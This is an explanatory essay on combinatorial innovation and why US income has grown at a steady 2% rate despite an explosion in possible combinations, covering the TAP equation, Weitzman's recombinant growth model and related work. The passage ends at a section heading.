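# Why innovation grows steadily although the number of possible combinations explodes

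## Combinatorial growth and measured growth

Combinatorial innovation is the creation of new technologies by combining existing ones. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter described innovation this way in 1911, and most later theories of technical change keep some version of the idea. The growth economist Charles Jones gives two examples in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022). Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. A modern machine for printing semiconductors weighs 180 tons and combines inputs from 5,000 suppliers. Jones also cites Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that about half of US patents in the 1800s rested on a novel combination of existing technologies, and that more than three quarters have in recent decades.

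Every successful combination is also a new part for further combinations. Once the light bulb existed, inventors could make desk lamps, spotlights and headlights. The biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the term "adjacent possible" for everything that could be made next from what already exists. In *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible* (2022), the economic historian Josef Taalbi uses it to sort innovations into those people have already discovered, those they could discover now by recombining what they have, and those still out of reach, as the headlight was until someone made a working bulb.

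If new inventions come from combining earlier ones, the number of possible inventions should grow at an ever faster rate. But measured technology and income in the United States have grown at a roughly steady percentage rate for a century and a half.

### How fast combinations multiply

A stock of N ideas contains N(N−1)/2 different pairs. 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 200 ideas make 19,900, so doubling the ideas roughly quadruples the pairs. But most inventions combine more than two things. Jones calls the parts ingredients and the result a recipe, and assumes that each ingredient is either in a recipe or out of it. Every additional ingredient then doubles the number of possible recipes, so N ingredients allow 2 to the power N of them. Ten ingredients allow 1,024 recipes, and 266 allow about 10 to the power 80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding five more ingredients,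 an increase of under 2%, multiplies that number by 32. Jones calls the growth in recipes combinatorial when N grows exponentially.

Real economies have far more than 266 ingredients. The US patent office sorts inventions into over 150,000 detailed subclasses, and the number of ways to combine those has more than 45,000 digits. Order can matter too, as in a manufacturing process. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) points out that twenty steps can be arranged in about 10¹⁸ sequences, and that someone trying one per second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them.

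The economist Paul Romer made this kind of arithmetic familiar in the 1990s by remarking that a children's chemistry set allows more distinct combinations than the universe has atoms. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, he gives a more modest example, counting the ways to mix four of the roughly 100 elements in whole-number proportions between 1 and 10. He arrives at 330 billion recipes, which would take the world's laboratories nearly a million years to test at a thousand a day. His count includes the same four elements again for each order in which they can be picked. Counting each set once leaves about 13 billion recipes, which would still take some 37,000 years to test. Neither figure accounts for temperature, pressure or mixtures of five or more elements.

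In the essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the economist Matt Clancy shows what happens when researchers test these combinations and add the useful ones to the stock of ideas. He starts with 100 ideas, has researchers test every pair once, and assumes that 1% of the pairs are useful (the hit rate). The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas, rounding down, which brings the stock to 149. Those 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and testing these yields another 60 ideas. Repeating these steps gives the following series.

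| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful new ideas | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 | 8,695% |

Over the first three rounds the growth looks exponential, at a little under 50% a round. In the sixth round the stock grows more than ninefold, and an eighth round would leave about 12 billion ideas. Growth speeds up because the stock after any round equals the original 100 ideas plus 1% of all the pairs tested so far, and 1% of the pairs among N ideas is close to N²/200. That is 200 for a stock of 200 ideas, but ten times the stock at 2,000 ideas and a hundred times at 20,000.

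### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The same contrast appears more cleanly in continuous time. Suppose that each existing invention leads to new ones at a fixed rate μ, whatever else exists. Then

dN/dt = μN,

and the solution is N(t) = N₀e^(μt), where N₀ is the stock at the start. This is exponential growth: the stock grows by a constant percentage per period and always takes the same time to double.

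If new inventions come from pairs instead, their number per year depends on the square of the stock. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, take this as their minimal model:

dN/dt = μN².

Dividing both sides by N shows that the percentage growth rate is now μN, so it rises as the stock rises. To solve the equation, note that 1/N falls by the same amount μ in every period. It starts at 1/N₀ and must therefore reach zero, at which point N is infinite. In symbols,

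N(t) = 1/(μ(t_s − t)), with t_s = 1/(μN₀).

This is hyperbolic growth, and t_s is the finite date at which the formula diverges. Suppose the stock starts at 100 inventions and initially grows by 2% a year under both laws. With exponential growth, it doubles about every 35 years and reaches 272 after 50 years. With hyperbolic growth, it first doubles after 25 years, then after another 12.5, then after another 6.25, and it doubles infinitely many times before year 50, which is t_s in this example.

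Pairwise combination is a special case. Solé and his co-authors also write the law with a general exponent, dN/dt = μN^(1+z). If z is above zero, N becomes infinite at a finite date, although a small z puts that date far off. Starting from 2% growth, z = 0.1 gives 500 years. If z is below zero, the percentage growth rate declines toward zero. Steady exponential growth therefore needs an exponent of one, or very close to it, and Jones shows that every model of steady growth contains a linear equation of this kind, explicitly or not. Economists have long been uncomfortable with relying on such a precise value. This requirement also makes steady growth harder to reconcile with pairwise combination, which on its own gives an exponent of two.

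The infinity need not be taken literally. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2024) compares continuous equations with round-by-round versions of the same process and finds that only the continuous ones reach infinity in a finite time. In the continuous equation a new idea can combine with others as soon as it appears, whereas in Clancy's example it has to wait for the next round, so the stock of ideas is finite after any number of rounds, even if it is extremely large. Growth is explosive in both cases because the percentage rate keeps rising.

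A hyperbolic curve can also fit past data well and then fail. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a 1960 paper cited by Bellina and colleagues, fitted one to world population from the year 1 to 1958. The date in the title is when the curve reaches infinity. World population fell below the curve decades before that date, because growth slowed as families in richer countries had fewer children.

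### The 2% record

Unlike these curves, US income per person has grown at a steady rate, roughly 2% a year for 150 years, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). At that rate, income doubles about every 35 years and grows nearly 20-fold over 150 years. Income fell sharply in the Great Depression and rebounded with the Second World War, after which growth returned to its earlier rate.

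Electric light was still experimental in the 1870s. Then came electrified factories, the internal combustion engine, aircraft, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet, yet none of these appears to have changed the long-run growth rate. This is odd because several of them also made research easier, through better instruments and faster calculation, and that feedback should speed up a combinatorial process. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which reproduces Jones's list, adds a more pessimistic reading, that perhaps all these inventions were needed just to keep growth at 2%.

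Measured growth has been steady enough to rule out many values of the exponent. If income itself had followed the general law above, starting at 2% growth 150 years ago, it would have become infinite in the 1920s with an exponent of two. Even an exponent of 1.1 would have raised growth to almost 3% by now, and 0.9 would have lowered it to about 1.5%.

Recent US growth has not been entirely steady, but it has mostly fallen below the long average rather than exploded. The Economic Innovation Group (2026) puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5% a year through the 2010s, after a slowdown that began in the middle to late 2000s. The record also omits the thousands of years in which income per person barely rose anywhere, before rising about tenfold worldwide within two centuries. Over two millennia, the curve looks much like the table above, and Clancy notes that several economists have read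 the Industrial Revolution as the start of a combinatorial explosion. That reading easily explains the slow start and the take-off, but it is harder to explain why the acceleration stopped, at least in the leading economy, and gave way to a century and a half of almost constant growth.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument over combinatorial growth is confused because "innovation" can refer to four different quantities: the number of possible combinations, the number that someone has tested, the number of useful inventions that result, and productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of work and other inputs. Each contributes to the next, but they need not grow at the same rate.

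Growth in the number of possible combinations does not increase the number of useful discoveries if testing capacity and the hit rate stay the same. Romer's imaginary laboratories test a thousand recipes a day, whether there are 13 billion or 330 billion possible recipes. With a 1% hit rate, they would find about 3,650 useful recipes a year in either case. Finding more would require more laboratories.

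The hit rate, the share of tested combinations that turn out to be useful, is fixed in Clancy's example but can vary. Edison tried thousands of materials before he found a filament that worked. Chemists mixing elements to see what came out had made hundreds of compounds when one of them, an oxide of copper, yttrium and barium, turned out to be a superconductor at unexpectedly high temperatures. The hit rate rises if inventors learn to guess better and falls if longer combinations fail more often. If it falls, a growing number of tests can yield a constant number of successes. These successes make up realized innovation, meaning inventions that people have made and found useful.

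The least obvious step is the one from useful inventions to productivity. Clancy points out that the light bulb was valuable because it gave better light than the candle, not because it gave people a second useful source of light. If only the best available method counts, a thousand new lamps worse than the current one add nothing to productivity, while one much better lamp may add a lot. The size of each improvement therefore matters as much as the number of improvements. Patents are a rough measure of useful inventions. According to Jones, the number granted each year to US inventors had no strong trend between about 1910 and 1990, yet income grew steadily. A constant number of inventions a year can produce exponential growth if each one raises productivity by a certain percentage rather than a fixed amount.

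Ingredients can also grow much faster than what people produce with them. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had available in the 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. How fast the ingredients grow also depends on what is counted as an ingredient. Bellina and colleagues find that the stock of US patents has grown exponentially since 1900, while the number of distinct technology codes that patent examiners use to classify them grew only linearly until about 1980.

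Income could thus follow almost any path even as the number of possible combinations explodes. Steady growth is puzzling only if we assume that realized innovation keeps pace with what is possible, and researchers disagree about which step between possible combinations and income fails to keep pace.

### The puzzle inside an industry, and five explanations

Taalbi states the puzzle for firms, where it has a testable consequence. If a firm's adjacent possible grows exponentially or faster with the number of innovations it has already made, and the size of the adjacent possible determines how fast the firm innovates, then a firm that is slightly ahead keeps pulling away from its rivals until it does practically all the innovating in its industry.

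Under the pair equation, dk/dt = μk², where k is a firm's own total of past innovations, a small lead quickly grows without limit. If one firm starts with 100 innovations and another with 90, the follower has reached only 900 when the leader's total diverges. Under the exponential law, the ratio stays at 100 to 90. Industries in which a single firm makes nearly every new product are rare, so something must keep firms from innovating as fast as their possible combinations would allow. Taalbi tests several versions of this idea against a century of Swedish product launches.

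Researchers have proposed five main limits that hold realized innovation down in this way. First, so few combinations may succeed, especially among those with many parts, that the explosion has not happened yet. This idea is built into the "TAP equation" (for "theory of the adjacent possible"). Second, testing may be the bottleneck. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) argues that potential ideas are abundant, so the ultimate limit to growth is the ability to turn them into usable form. Third, better ideas may become so rare as technology improves that even a combinatorial number of tries yields only steady progress, as Jones argues in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. Fourth, Solé and colleagues propose obsolescence as the limit, because inventors stop drawing on old technologies and the stock available for combining falls behind the total. Fifth, research takes people, and the number of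 researchers may set the pace of growth no matter how many combinations remain untried.

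## The explosion is only delayed: low success rates

Growth has been steady only for the past century and a half. Stuart Kauffman and several co-authors argue that the longer record looks as a combinatorial process should, with ages of slow change followed by a sudden rise. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019) estimate in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* that our ancestors had perhaps a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago, several hundred by the time of the Cro-Magnons, and thousands of tools in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago, compared with billions today. Income took off later. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) put world output per person in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* at 450 to 700 dollars a year (in 1990 prices) before the Industrial Revolution, about 870 in 1870 and over 7,600 in 2008.

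In this explanation, the explosion takes a long time to arrive because most combinations fail. The best-known illustration is the economist George Akerlof's "chicken ice cream". Both ingredients exist and anyone can mix them, but hardly anyone wants the result. If very few combinations work, a small stock of tools only rarely produces a new tool. It may take thousands of years for the stock to grow so large that even a tiny share of its combinations is a large number.

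Koppl and his co-authors call their account "deflationary" because it gives the Industrial Revolution no special cause, such as Calvinism or England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. People had been modifying and combining things in the same way since the first composite tools, about 300,000 years ago, and sooner or later the number of goods was bound to surge somewhere. Income lagged behind technology because population rose whenever output did, until output began to grow too fast for population to keep up.

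### The TAP equation

The TAP equation turns this account into arithmetic. With N(t) for the number of different items in period t, it reads

N(t+1) = (1 − δ)N(t) + Σ αᵢ C(N(t), i).

The first term is what remains of the old stock after a share δ, the extinction rate, has disappeared, as harness shops did when cars replaced carriages. In the second term, C(N, i) is the number of sets of i items that a stock of N contains, so C(N, 2) is N(N−1)/2 pairs. The success weight αᵢ is the share of those sets that become new items in one period. The weights fall as i rises, because many parts are harder to fit together than two. The sum runs from pairs up to the one set that contains all N items. Some versions start it at i = 1, so that modifying a single item can also produce a new one.

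Koppl and his co-authors split each weight into two factors, P and αᵢ. In *Technology*, Felin and Singell explain αᵢ as the share of i-part combinations plausible enough for someone to try, and P, the hit rate, as the chance that a plausible one works.

*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023) calculates that if every combination succeeds and nothing disappears, a stock of 2 items grows to 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10³⁸. If only 1% of combinations succeed in each period, the same stock takes 85 periods to explode, and at 0.01% it takes 7,800. For most of that time, the stock barely grows. This plateau ends abruptly because each additional item at least doubles the number of possible combinations, and so at least halves the wait for the next one. A lower success rate lengthens the plateau roughly in proportion but does not prevent the explosion.

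Losses do not produce steady growth either. Any starting stock has a critical extinction rate, above which it shrinks to nothing and below which it still explodes. In one example from Cortês and colleagues, the critical rate is 0.5% per period. The stock explodes after 85 periods with no extinction, after 167 at a rate of 0.4%, and after 686 at 0.4999%. Keeping the stock constant would require an exact balance, which any small disturbance would upset.

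Steel and colleagues prove a stronger result for a version in which new items appear and old ones vanish at random. With probability one, the stock either explodes or dies out, and the expected time until either happens is finite. Of their ten simulations with an extinction rate of 1%, seven exploded and three died out. Runs that reached about 100 items exploded soon afterwards. Adding geography does not seem to prevent the explosion. In *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023), innovation spreads through space in waves, and the model still produces explosive growth or, in some cases, extinction.

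### Two tests against data

Koppl and his co-authors fitted the equation to world output from AD 1 to 2015. They used the number of goods as the measure of technology in a standard production function, alongside capital and labor, and assumed that a quarter of output goes into new capital. They started with 50 or 88 goods, set P at about 0.0006, and limited combinations to at most four parts. With these weights, about four in every million pairs and about one in every million sets of four become new goods each period. The simulated curve stays low for most of two millennia and then rises steeply, much like actual output.

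The fit is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. The model takes population from historical estimates instead of predicting it, so part of the late rise in output was already in the input data. P multiplies every term in the sum, so it mainly affects when the take-off happens. Halving P roughly doubles the wait, so choosing P is close to choosing the date. The economist Arthur Diamond makes this complaint in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026), where he calls the model a curve-fitting exercise and asks what independent evidence there is that only 6 in 10,000 plausible combinations succeed.

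Diamond also objects to the limit of four parts, since even a simple pencil has five basic components. He suspects that the long plateau depends on this limit, and he is right for these weights. The weights fall only with the square of the number of parts, while 50 goods can form about 10¹⁵ sets. Without the limit, the model would produce about 30 million new goods in its first period.

*Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) tested the model on world output again and on US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. The patent test looks at how many descendants each patent has, counting the later patents that cite it, the patents that cite those, and so on. The physicist Sergi Valverde traced the descendants of several million patents and found that most have few, while a small number have very many. The counts follow a power law with a slope of 1.30. The TAP equation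 gives slopes between 1.10 and 1.35, depending on its parameters, according to ProSocial World's *Technological Evolution and the Inevitability of the Anthropocene* (2025), an article by the researcher who ran the simulations.

This match supports the idea that inventions build on several earlier ones, but it isn't evidence of how fast inventions appear. If the same patents had appeared in the same order at a constant pace, each would have the same descendants. The citations are also imperfect evidence of ancestry, because patent examiners add about 40% of them, as Diamond points out.

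The number of patents over time is a more direct test. In the data Bellina and colleagues use, it grew very rapidly until about 1860 but did not explode after that. They can reproduce its exponential growth even with a TAP equation whose weights never change, by treating the patent office's technology codes as the ingredients and patents as the products. The number of patents then grows exponentially with the number of codes, so when the number of codes grows linearly, the number of patents grows at a steady percentage rate. But this growth is steady because new patents do not become ingredients for later ones, which removes the feedback that caused the explosion in the original model. The slow growth of the ingredients remains unexplained.

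### Can a low hit rate produce steady growth?

In the TAP equation a combination that fails can succeed in a later period, so with no extinction any success rate above zero eventually leads to an explosion. The result is different if inventors test each combination once and a failure is final, as in Clancy's example with 100 ideas. With p for the hit rate, testing all the pairs among N ideas adds about pN²/2 to the original stock N₀, so growth stops if the stock reaches a size at which

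N = N₀ + pN²/2.

(For simplicity this counts N²/2 pairs instead of N(N−1)/2.) The lower solution of this quadratic equation is

N = (1 − √(1 − 2pN₀))/p,

and it exists only if 2pN₀ is at most one. The threshold is therefore p = 1/(2N₀), which for 100 starting ideas is 0.5%. With a hit rate of 0.1%, the stock stops growing near 106 ideas, and with 0.4% it stops near 138. Above 0.5% there is no stopping point and the stock explodes.

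The threshold exists because a new idea can pair with each of the N existing ideas, and at a hit rate of p, pN of those pairs succeed. If pN is below one, each batch of new ideas leads to a smaller one. At a hit rate of 0.1%, the first 4,950 pairs produce about 5 new ideas, these 5 form roughly 510 new pairs, and those produce about half an idea. Growth can sustain itself only once the stock passes 1/p, which here is 1,000. The untested pairs at the start add some ideas, but they at most double the stock unless they lead to an explosion.

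A hit rate just above the threshold only delays the explosion. At 0.6%, growth slows from 30% in the first round to 9% in the fifth, stays close to 10% for several rounds, then speeds up again and exceeds 100% in the twelfth. Growth stays near 10% only while the stock of ideas rises by about 40%, from about 170 to 240, whereas US income has grown nearly 20-fold at a steady rate.

For growth to stay steady, the hit rate p must keep falling in inverse proportion to the stock N, so that pN stays constant at slightly more than one. For growth of 2% a round, pN has to be 1.03. When the stock has grown 20-fold, the hit rate must be a twentieth of what it was. If it had fallen only 19-fold and then kept falling in inverse proportion to the stock, growth would eventually settle at about 5.5% instead of 2%. The hit rate must fall faster if inventors combine more parts at a time. With three parts,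 it has to fall in inverse proportion to the square of the stock, and if inventors try every possible combination, it has to fall almost as fast as 2 to the power N rises.

A low success rate does not by itself explain such a fall. Jones instead derives one from the distribution of idea quality. There is also reason to expect the hit rate to rise. Felin and Singell point out that someone pressing keys at random on a 50-key typewriter has about one chance in 98 quadrillion of typing "technology", and argue that inventors succeed because they use theories to choose which combinations to try. The Wright brothers, for example, did not experiment with unrelated objects such as locomotives and ink pots. The weights in the TAP equation depend only on how many parts a combination has, not on what the parts are. If science improves the choice of parts, the hit rate goes up, and the explosion should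 come sooner.

### Limiting the number of parts

Real inventors cannot combine thousands of things at once, but limiting the number of parts in the equation makes little difference if the weights fall steeply. Steel and colleagues give an example that starts with 10 items and makes each additional part reduce the chance of success a hundredfold. Without any limit, the stock explodes after 242 periods on average. In their simulations with at most four parts, it took about 250 periods to reach 5,000 items. Applying their formula to modifications and pairs alone gives about 310 periods.

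If a combination can have at most k parts, the number of new items eventually grows in proportion to N to the power k, so any k of two or more gives hyperbolic growth. The model gives exponential growth only at k = 1, where each new item comes from modifying a single old one. In this example, that growth would be 1% a period forever. A limit on the number of parts can therefore delay the explosion but cannot prevent it as long as any two items can combine. Steel and his co-authors proved that the stock must either explode or die out, but their proof covers only pairs.

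### A century and a half without acceleration

The main objection to the delay account is that growth in the leading economy did not keep speeding up after the supposed take-off. The mismatch is worse when more than two goods can combine. In the model that Koppl and his co-authors fitted to world output, four-part combinations already provide about 85% of new goods at the start, so the number of goods added per period soon becomes roughly proportional to the fourth power of the stock. Under such a law, a stock growing at 2% a year reaches infinity in about 17 years in the continuous formula, compared with 50 years when only pairs combine. Its growth rate doubles in a little over eight years, whereas the US growth rate has stayed near 2% for 150 years.

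Diamond adds that several economists think innovation has slowed in recent decades. He also asks why technology advanced so much faster in South Korea than in North Korea, although both started with the same technology in 1945. The 2018 paper partly answers this by allowing that rulers who seize what others make lower the success rate, P. But if the wait is inversely proportional to P, a society with half the success rate waits twice as long. Institutions could then move the take-off by centuries, which leaves a large role for the special causes that the account was meant to make less important.

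The growth rate barely changed in the leading economy, where new combinations should show up first. Defenders could reply that they fitted the model to the whole world, where growth kept rising well into the twentieth century as more countries industrialized. But much of that acceleration came from poorer countries adopting technologies that already existed.

Koppl and colleagues suggest a second reply. World population also followed an accelerating curve until birth rates fell, and they ask whether incomes and the variety of goods might be heading for a similar change. This could well be right, but low success rates would then explain only the rise before the change, not the steady growth that came after it. Fitted curves don't help to date the change either. According to Bellina and colleagues, an earlier curve fitted to world output per person reached infinity in 2005.

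A third possibility is that the explosion has not started yet. Cortês and colleagues study a variant in which improving single items is far easier than combining several. In their example, the stock grows by 1% a period for about 210 periods and then suddenly explodes, with almost no warning in the curve. This is the only TAP variant they examine with a long phase of steady growth, and 150 years of growth at 2% would fit it well. But it cannot also account for the Industrial Revolution, because its steady phase comes before the combinatorial explosion, not after it. With so little warning, we also cannot tell from past growth whether this variant is right or no explosion will ever come.

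The same paper briefly proposes another way out but leaves it for future work: a "logistic" TAP equation in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test. In the standard equation, people try a fixed share of all possible combinations in every period, so the amount of testing explodes along with the number of combinations, and the testing uses no resources.

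## Testing is the scarce step

In Weitzman's model, testing new combinations takes resources. Weitzman compares inventors to an agricultural research station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. A station with 100 varieties can list all 4,950 possible crosses in an afternoon, but it needs land, staff and a growing season to find out which are any good. If the number of possible crosses grows faster than the land for testing them, the land limits how quickly the station finds better varieties.

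### How the model works

Let N be the stock of useful ideas and H the number of new pairs, meaning those that include at least one idea from the latest round. The economy spends a share s of its output Y on research and divides the money equally among the new pairs, so each pair gets sY/H. The chance that a pair becomes a useful idea, written π, depends on this amount. The number of new ideas in a period is therefore

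ΔN = H × π(sY/H).

A pair has no chance of producing a new idea if no money is spent on it. More money raises the chance, but each extra dollar adds no more than the one before, and the chance eventually levels off because some pairs, such as chicken and ice cream, won't work however much is spent on them. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, points out that this formula has constant returns, so doubling both the number of pairs and the money doubles the number of ideas. Doubling only the pairs produces fewer ideas than that, because each pair then gets half the money.

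At first there are few pairs and plenty of money for each, so the chance of success is close to its maximum, p, and ΔN is roughly pH. The supply of pairs limits growth at this stage, and growth speeds up, as in Clancy's table.

That phase cannot last. At a steady growth rate, the number of new pairs rises with the square of the stock of ideas, while output can't outgrow the ideas that drive it. The money per pair therefore shrinks toward zero. For small amounts of money π is nearly a straight line, π(x) ≈ π′(0)x, where π′(0) is the chance of success that the first dollar buys. Putting this into the formula gives

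ΔN ≈ H × π′(0) × sY/H = π′(0)sY.

The number of pairs, H, cancels out. Each idea now costs a fixed 1/π′(0) dollars, so only the research budget limits the number of ideas.

A constant price leads to constant growth only if the budget grows as fast as the stock of ideas. In the model, with a fixed number of workers, doubling both capital and ideas doubles output. If capital grows as fast as ideas, output is therefore proportional to ideas, Y = bN, and the budget grows at the same rate. Dividing the last equation by N then gives a constant growth rate of π′(0)sb.

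Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, derive the cost of a useful idea at every stage, not only in the long run. Each new idea brings N new pairs with it, and one of those has to succeed to keep ideas arriving at the same rate. Suppose that spending x million dollars on a pair gives it a chance of 1% × x/(1 + x). Their formula then gives these costs:

| Stock of ideas | Chance needed per pair | Spending per pair | Cost per useful idea |
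|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5% | $1,000,000 | $200 million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | $111,000 | $111 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | $10,100 | $101 million |

With fewer than 100 ideas, no budget is large enough, because 1% of fewer than 100 pairs is less than one success. Above 100, ideas get cheaper as pairs become plentiful, and the cost settles at $100 million. The values in the second column fall in inverse proportion to the stock of ideas. Steady growth requires this fall, which low success rates alone could not explain. Here a shortage of money causes it, whatever the quality of the pairs.

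### The 100-ideas example with a price

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* adds a cost to the example of 100 ideas in which 1% of pairs are useful. Each test costs $1 million, and the economy produces $21 trillion a year, as the United States did in 2020. If it spent everything on research, it could test 21 million pairs a year. Suppose each round takes one year.

The economy can afford to test every new pair for six rounds. Testing the 1,572,075 new pairs in the sixth round costs about $1.6 trillion, or 7.5% of output. The seventh round has 152,963,460 new pairs, and testing them all would cost $153 trillion, more than seven times output. If the economy could pay for that, the eighth round would have about 1.2 trillion new pairs.

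The timing of this crossing barely depends on the numbers chosen. The United States spends about 3.5% of its output on research and development. If only that share went to tests, it would pay for 735,000 of them, and possibilities would overtake capacity in round six instead of seven. If the cost of a test fell a hundredfold, from $1 million to $10,000, the crossing would move from round seven to round eight, so explosive growth would last one round longer.

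Clancy concludes that the economy must grow exponentially from then on, but the capacity limit alone does not ensure this. If output stayed at $21 trillion and all of it went into research, the stock would gain 210,000 ideas every year. Its growth would slow from 92% in the second year after the crossing to 48% in the third and 11% in the tenth. Growth becomes exponential only if the new ideas raise output and part of the extra output pays for more tests.

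Suppose output rises in proportion to the number of ideas. With a stock of 17,591 ideas, 2% growth requires 352 new ones. Finding them takes 35,200 tests, which cost about $35 billion, or 0.17% of output. A year later there are 2% more ideas and 2% more output, so the same 0.17% pays for 2% more tests, and growth is again 2%. Clancy compares this to an animal population with unlimited food, where each animal has a fixed number of young.

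### When growth halts, stays steady or diverges

According to Clancy, Weitzman distinguishes three cases. Growth can halt if ideas get harder to combine as they accumulate and ideas matter enough for progress (an economy that could grow just by adding machines would not need them). Growth can diverge to infinity if ideas get easier to combine. Between these two cases, growth stays exponential.

Suppose the cost of a useful idea is proportional to N to the power θ, and output is proportional to N. The number of new ideas per year is then proportional to N to the power 1 − θ, as in the general law of Solé and colleagues. Growth is exponential only if θ is zero. It fades if θ is above zero and becomes hyperbolic if θ is below zero. If the exponent 1 − θ had been 0.9 or 1.1, the cost of an idea would have risen or fallen by only about 30% in 150 years, but US growth would have moved visibly away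 from 2%. The US record therefore leaves room for only a small drift in the cost of ideas over that period, unless the share of output spent on research changed to compensate.

The steady case therefore requires the cost of a useful idea, including failed attempts, to settle at a positive constant measured in output. In Weitzman's notation, π′(0) must be finite and must not change as ideas accumulate. It would be infinite if, for example, the chance of success were proportional to the square root of the money spent on a pair. Spreading the same budget over four times as many pairs would then halve the chance for each and double the number of successes. Ideas would keep getting cheaper as the number of pairs grew, and growth would be hyperbolic even though every test used up resources. Weitzman's result requires that spreading money ever more thinly brings no such gain. That is plausible for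 physical tests, since nobody would learn anything from a thousandth of a clinical trial.

The second half is harder to defend, because people do much of the testing and their pay rises with output. If a test takes a fixed number of hours, its labor cost doubles when wages double. In the example, a $1 million test must still cost $1 million after incomes have grown 20-fold, so it must use a twentieth of the labor. Better instruments have cut labor that much for some tests, such as reading a stretch of DNA. It is much less clear whether they have done so for tests in which doctors and nurses must see each patient.

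The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports evidence for a constant cost. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues followed the research spending, patents and growth of US firms over more than four decades. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as they used to. This is close to the quantity in the model, but a patent count gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transistor. If firms now patent smaller advances, the cost of an idea of a given size may have risen.

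A more recent model, in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), subtracts the costs of generating and validating ideas from what research adds to the stock of knowledge. These costs escalate as the stock grows, and if they come to dominate, knowledge stagnates or even shrinks. If additions and costs grow at the same rate, growth is constant only when their coefficients match exactly, which the paper calls a knife-edge.

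### When society chooses how much to test

Weitzman fixes the share of output that goes to research. Tsur and Zemel let a planner choose it, to give households the best possible consumption over time. The planner splits investment between capital and research so that the last dollar earns the same return in both. In the long run the research share settles at a constant, as Weitzman had assumed, and the growth rate is

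g = (r − ρ)/σ,

where r is the long-run return on investment, ρ measures how impatient people are, and σ measures how strongly they dislike uneven consumption. A return of 5%, impatience of 1% and σ = 2 give growth of 2%.

The return depends on how cheaply research produces ideas. If a third of income goes to capital, doubling the cost of an idea in this example cuts the return to about 3.1% and growth to 1.1%. If an idea costs eleven times as much, the return falls to the level of impatience and research is no longer worth paying for. Growth then stops altogether instead of slowing down, and any economy would eventually reach this point if the cost kept rising with the stock of ideas.

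Growth can also fail to start. Tsur and Zemel prove that for any initial stock of ideas there may be a minimum amount of capital below which an economy never sustains research and ends up stagnating, even if the long-run return is high enough for growth. Of two countries with the same knowledge, the richer could then keep growing while the poorer stagnates. The TAP equation can't produce this difference because its outcome depends only on the size of the stock and the success rate.

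With the numbers above, the planner would spend about 27% of income on research, while the United States spends 3.5%. Part of the gap could be real underinvestment, since inventors capture only some of the benefit of their ideas. The rest may arise because official figures for research and development leave out much of the spending needed to turn an idea into something people use.

### What a test consists of

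Weitzman's example of Edison's search for a filament shows that testing includes choosing what to try, building it, running the trial, judging the result and getting people to adopt it.

Edison narrowed his choice of materials by working out that the filament needed a high electrical resistance, because otherwise the copper wires leading to each house would be too thick to afford. His staff at Menlo Park baked thread, paper and plant fibers into carbon, sealed them in glass bulbs and pumped out the air. To run the trial, they switched on the lamp and waited. In October 1879 a filament of cotton thread lasted more than half a day, and bamboo later lasted over a thousand hours. Judging the result was easy because anyone could see whether the lamp was still lit. Adoption took much longer because Edison's company had to build generators, lay cables and compete with gas, and in 1920 only about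 a third of American homes had electricity.

In modern drug development, much of the cost lies in testing. Teng, an economist at Yale, notes that researchers look for new drugs by varying and recombining known chemical structures. Chemists made semaglutide by altering a gut hormone that normally disappears from the blood within minutes and attaching a fatty chain, so that one injection works for a week. Making enough of the drug for a trial is expensive but routine. Running the trial is both slow and expensive. The SELECT trial, published in 2023, tested whether semaglutide prevents heart attacks and strokes by giving 17,604 people in 41 countries weekly injections of the drug or a placebo for an average of nearly three years. Over slightly more than three years, 8.0% of the placebo group had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, compared with 6.5% of the semaglutide group. A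 trial with a few hundred people could not have detected that difference. Specialists who did not know who had received the drug checked each case, and regulators then reviewed the whole trial. After that, doctors still had to prescribe the drug and insurers had to agree to pay for it.

The model adds up all these costs into one sum of money per pair, which obscures two limits. First, making a step cheaper saves at most that step's share of the total. If choosing and building make up a fifth of the cost, doing both for free allows only 25% more tests. Second, in some steps, money cannot replace time. A larger budget could have paid for more patients in SELECT and so given a somewhat earlier answer, but nobody can learn in a month whether a drug prevents heart attacks over three years. This makes waiting a weak link, meaning a step that the others cannot replace.

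### Poincaré on choosing

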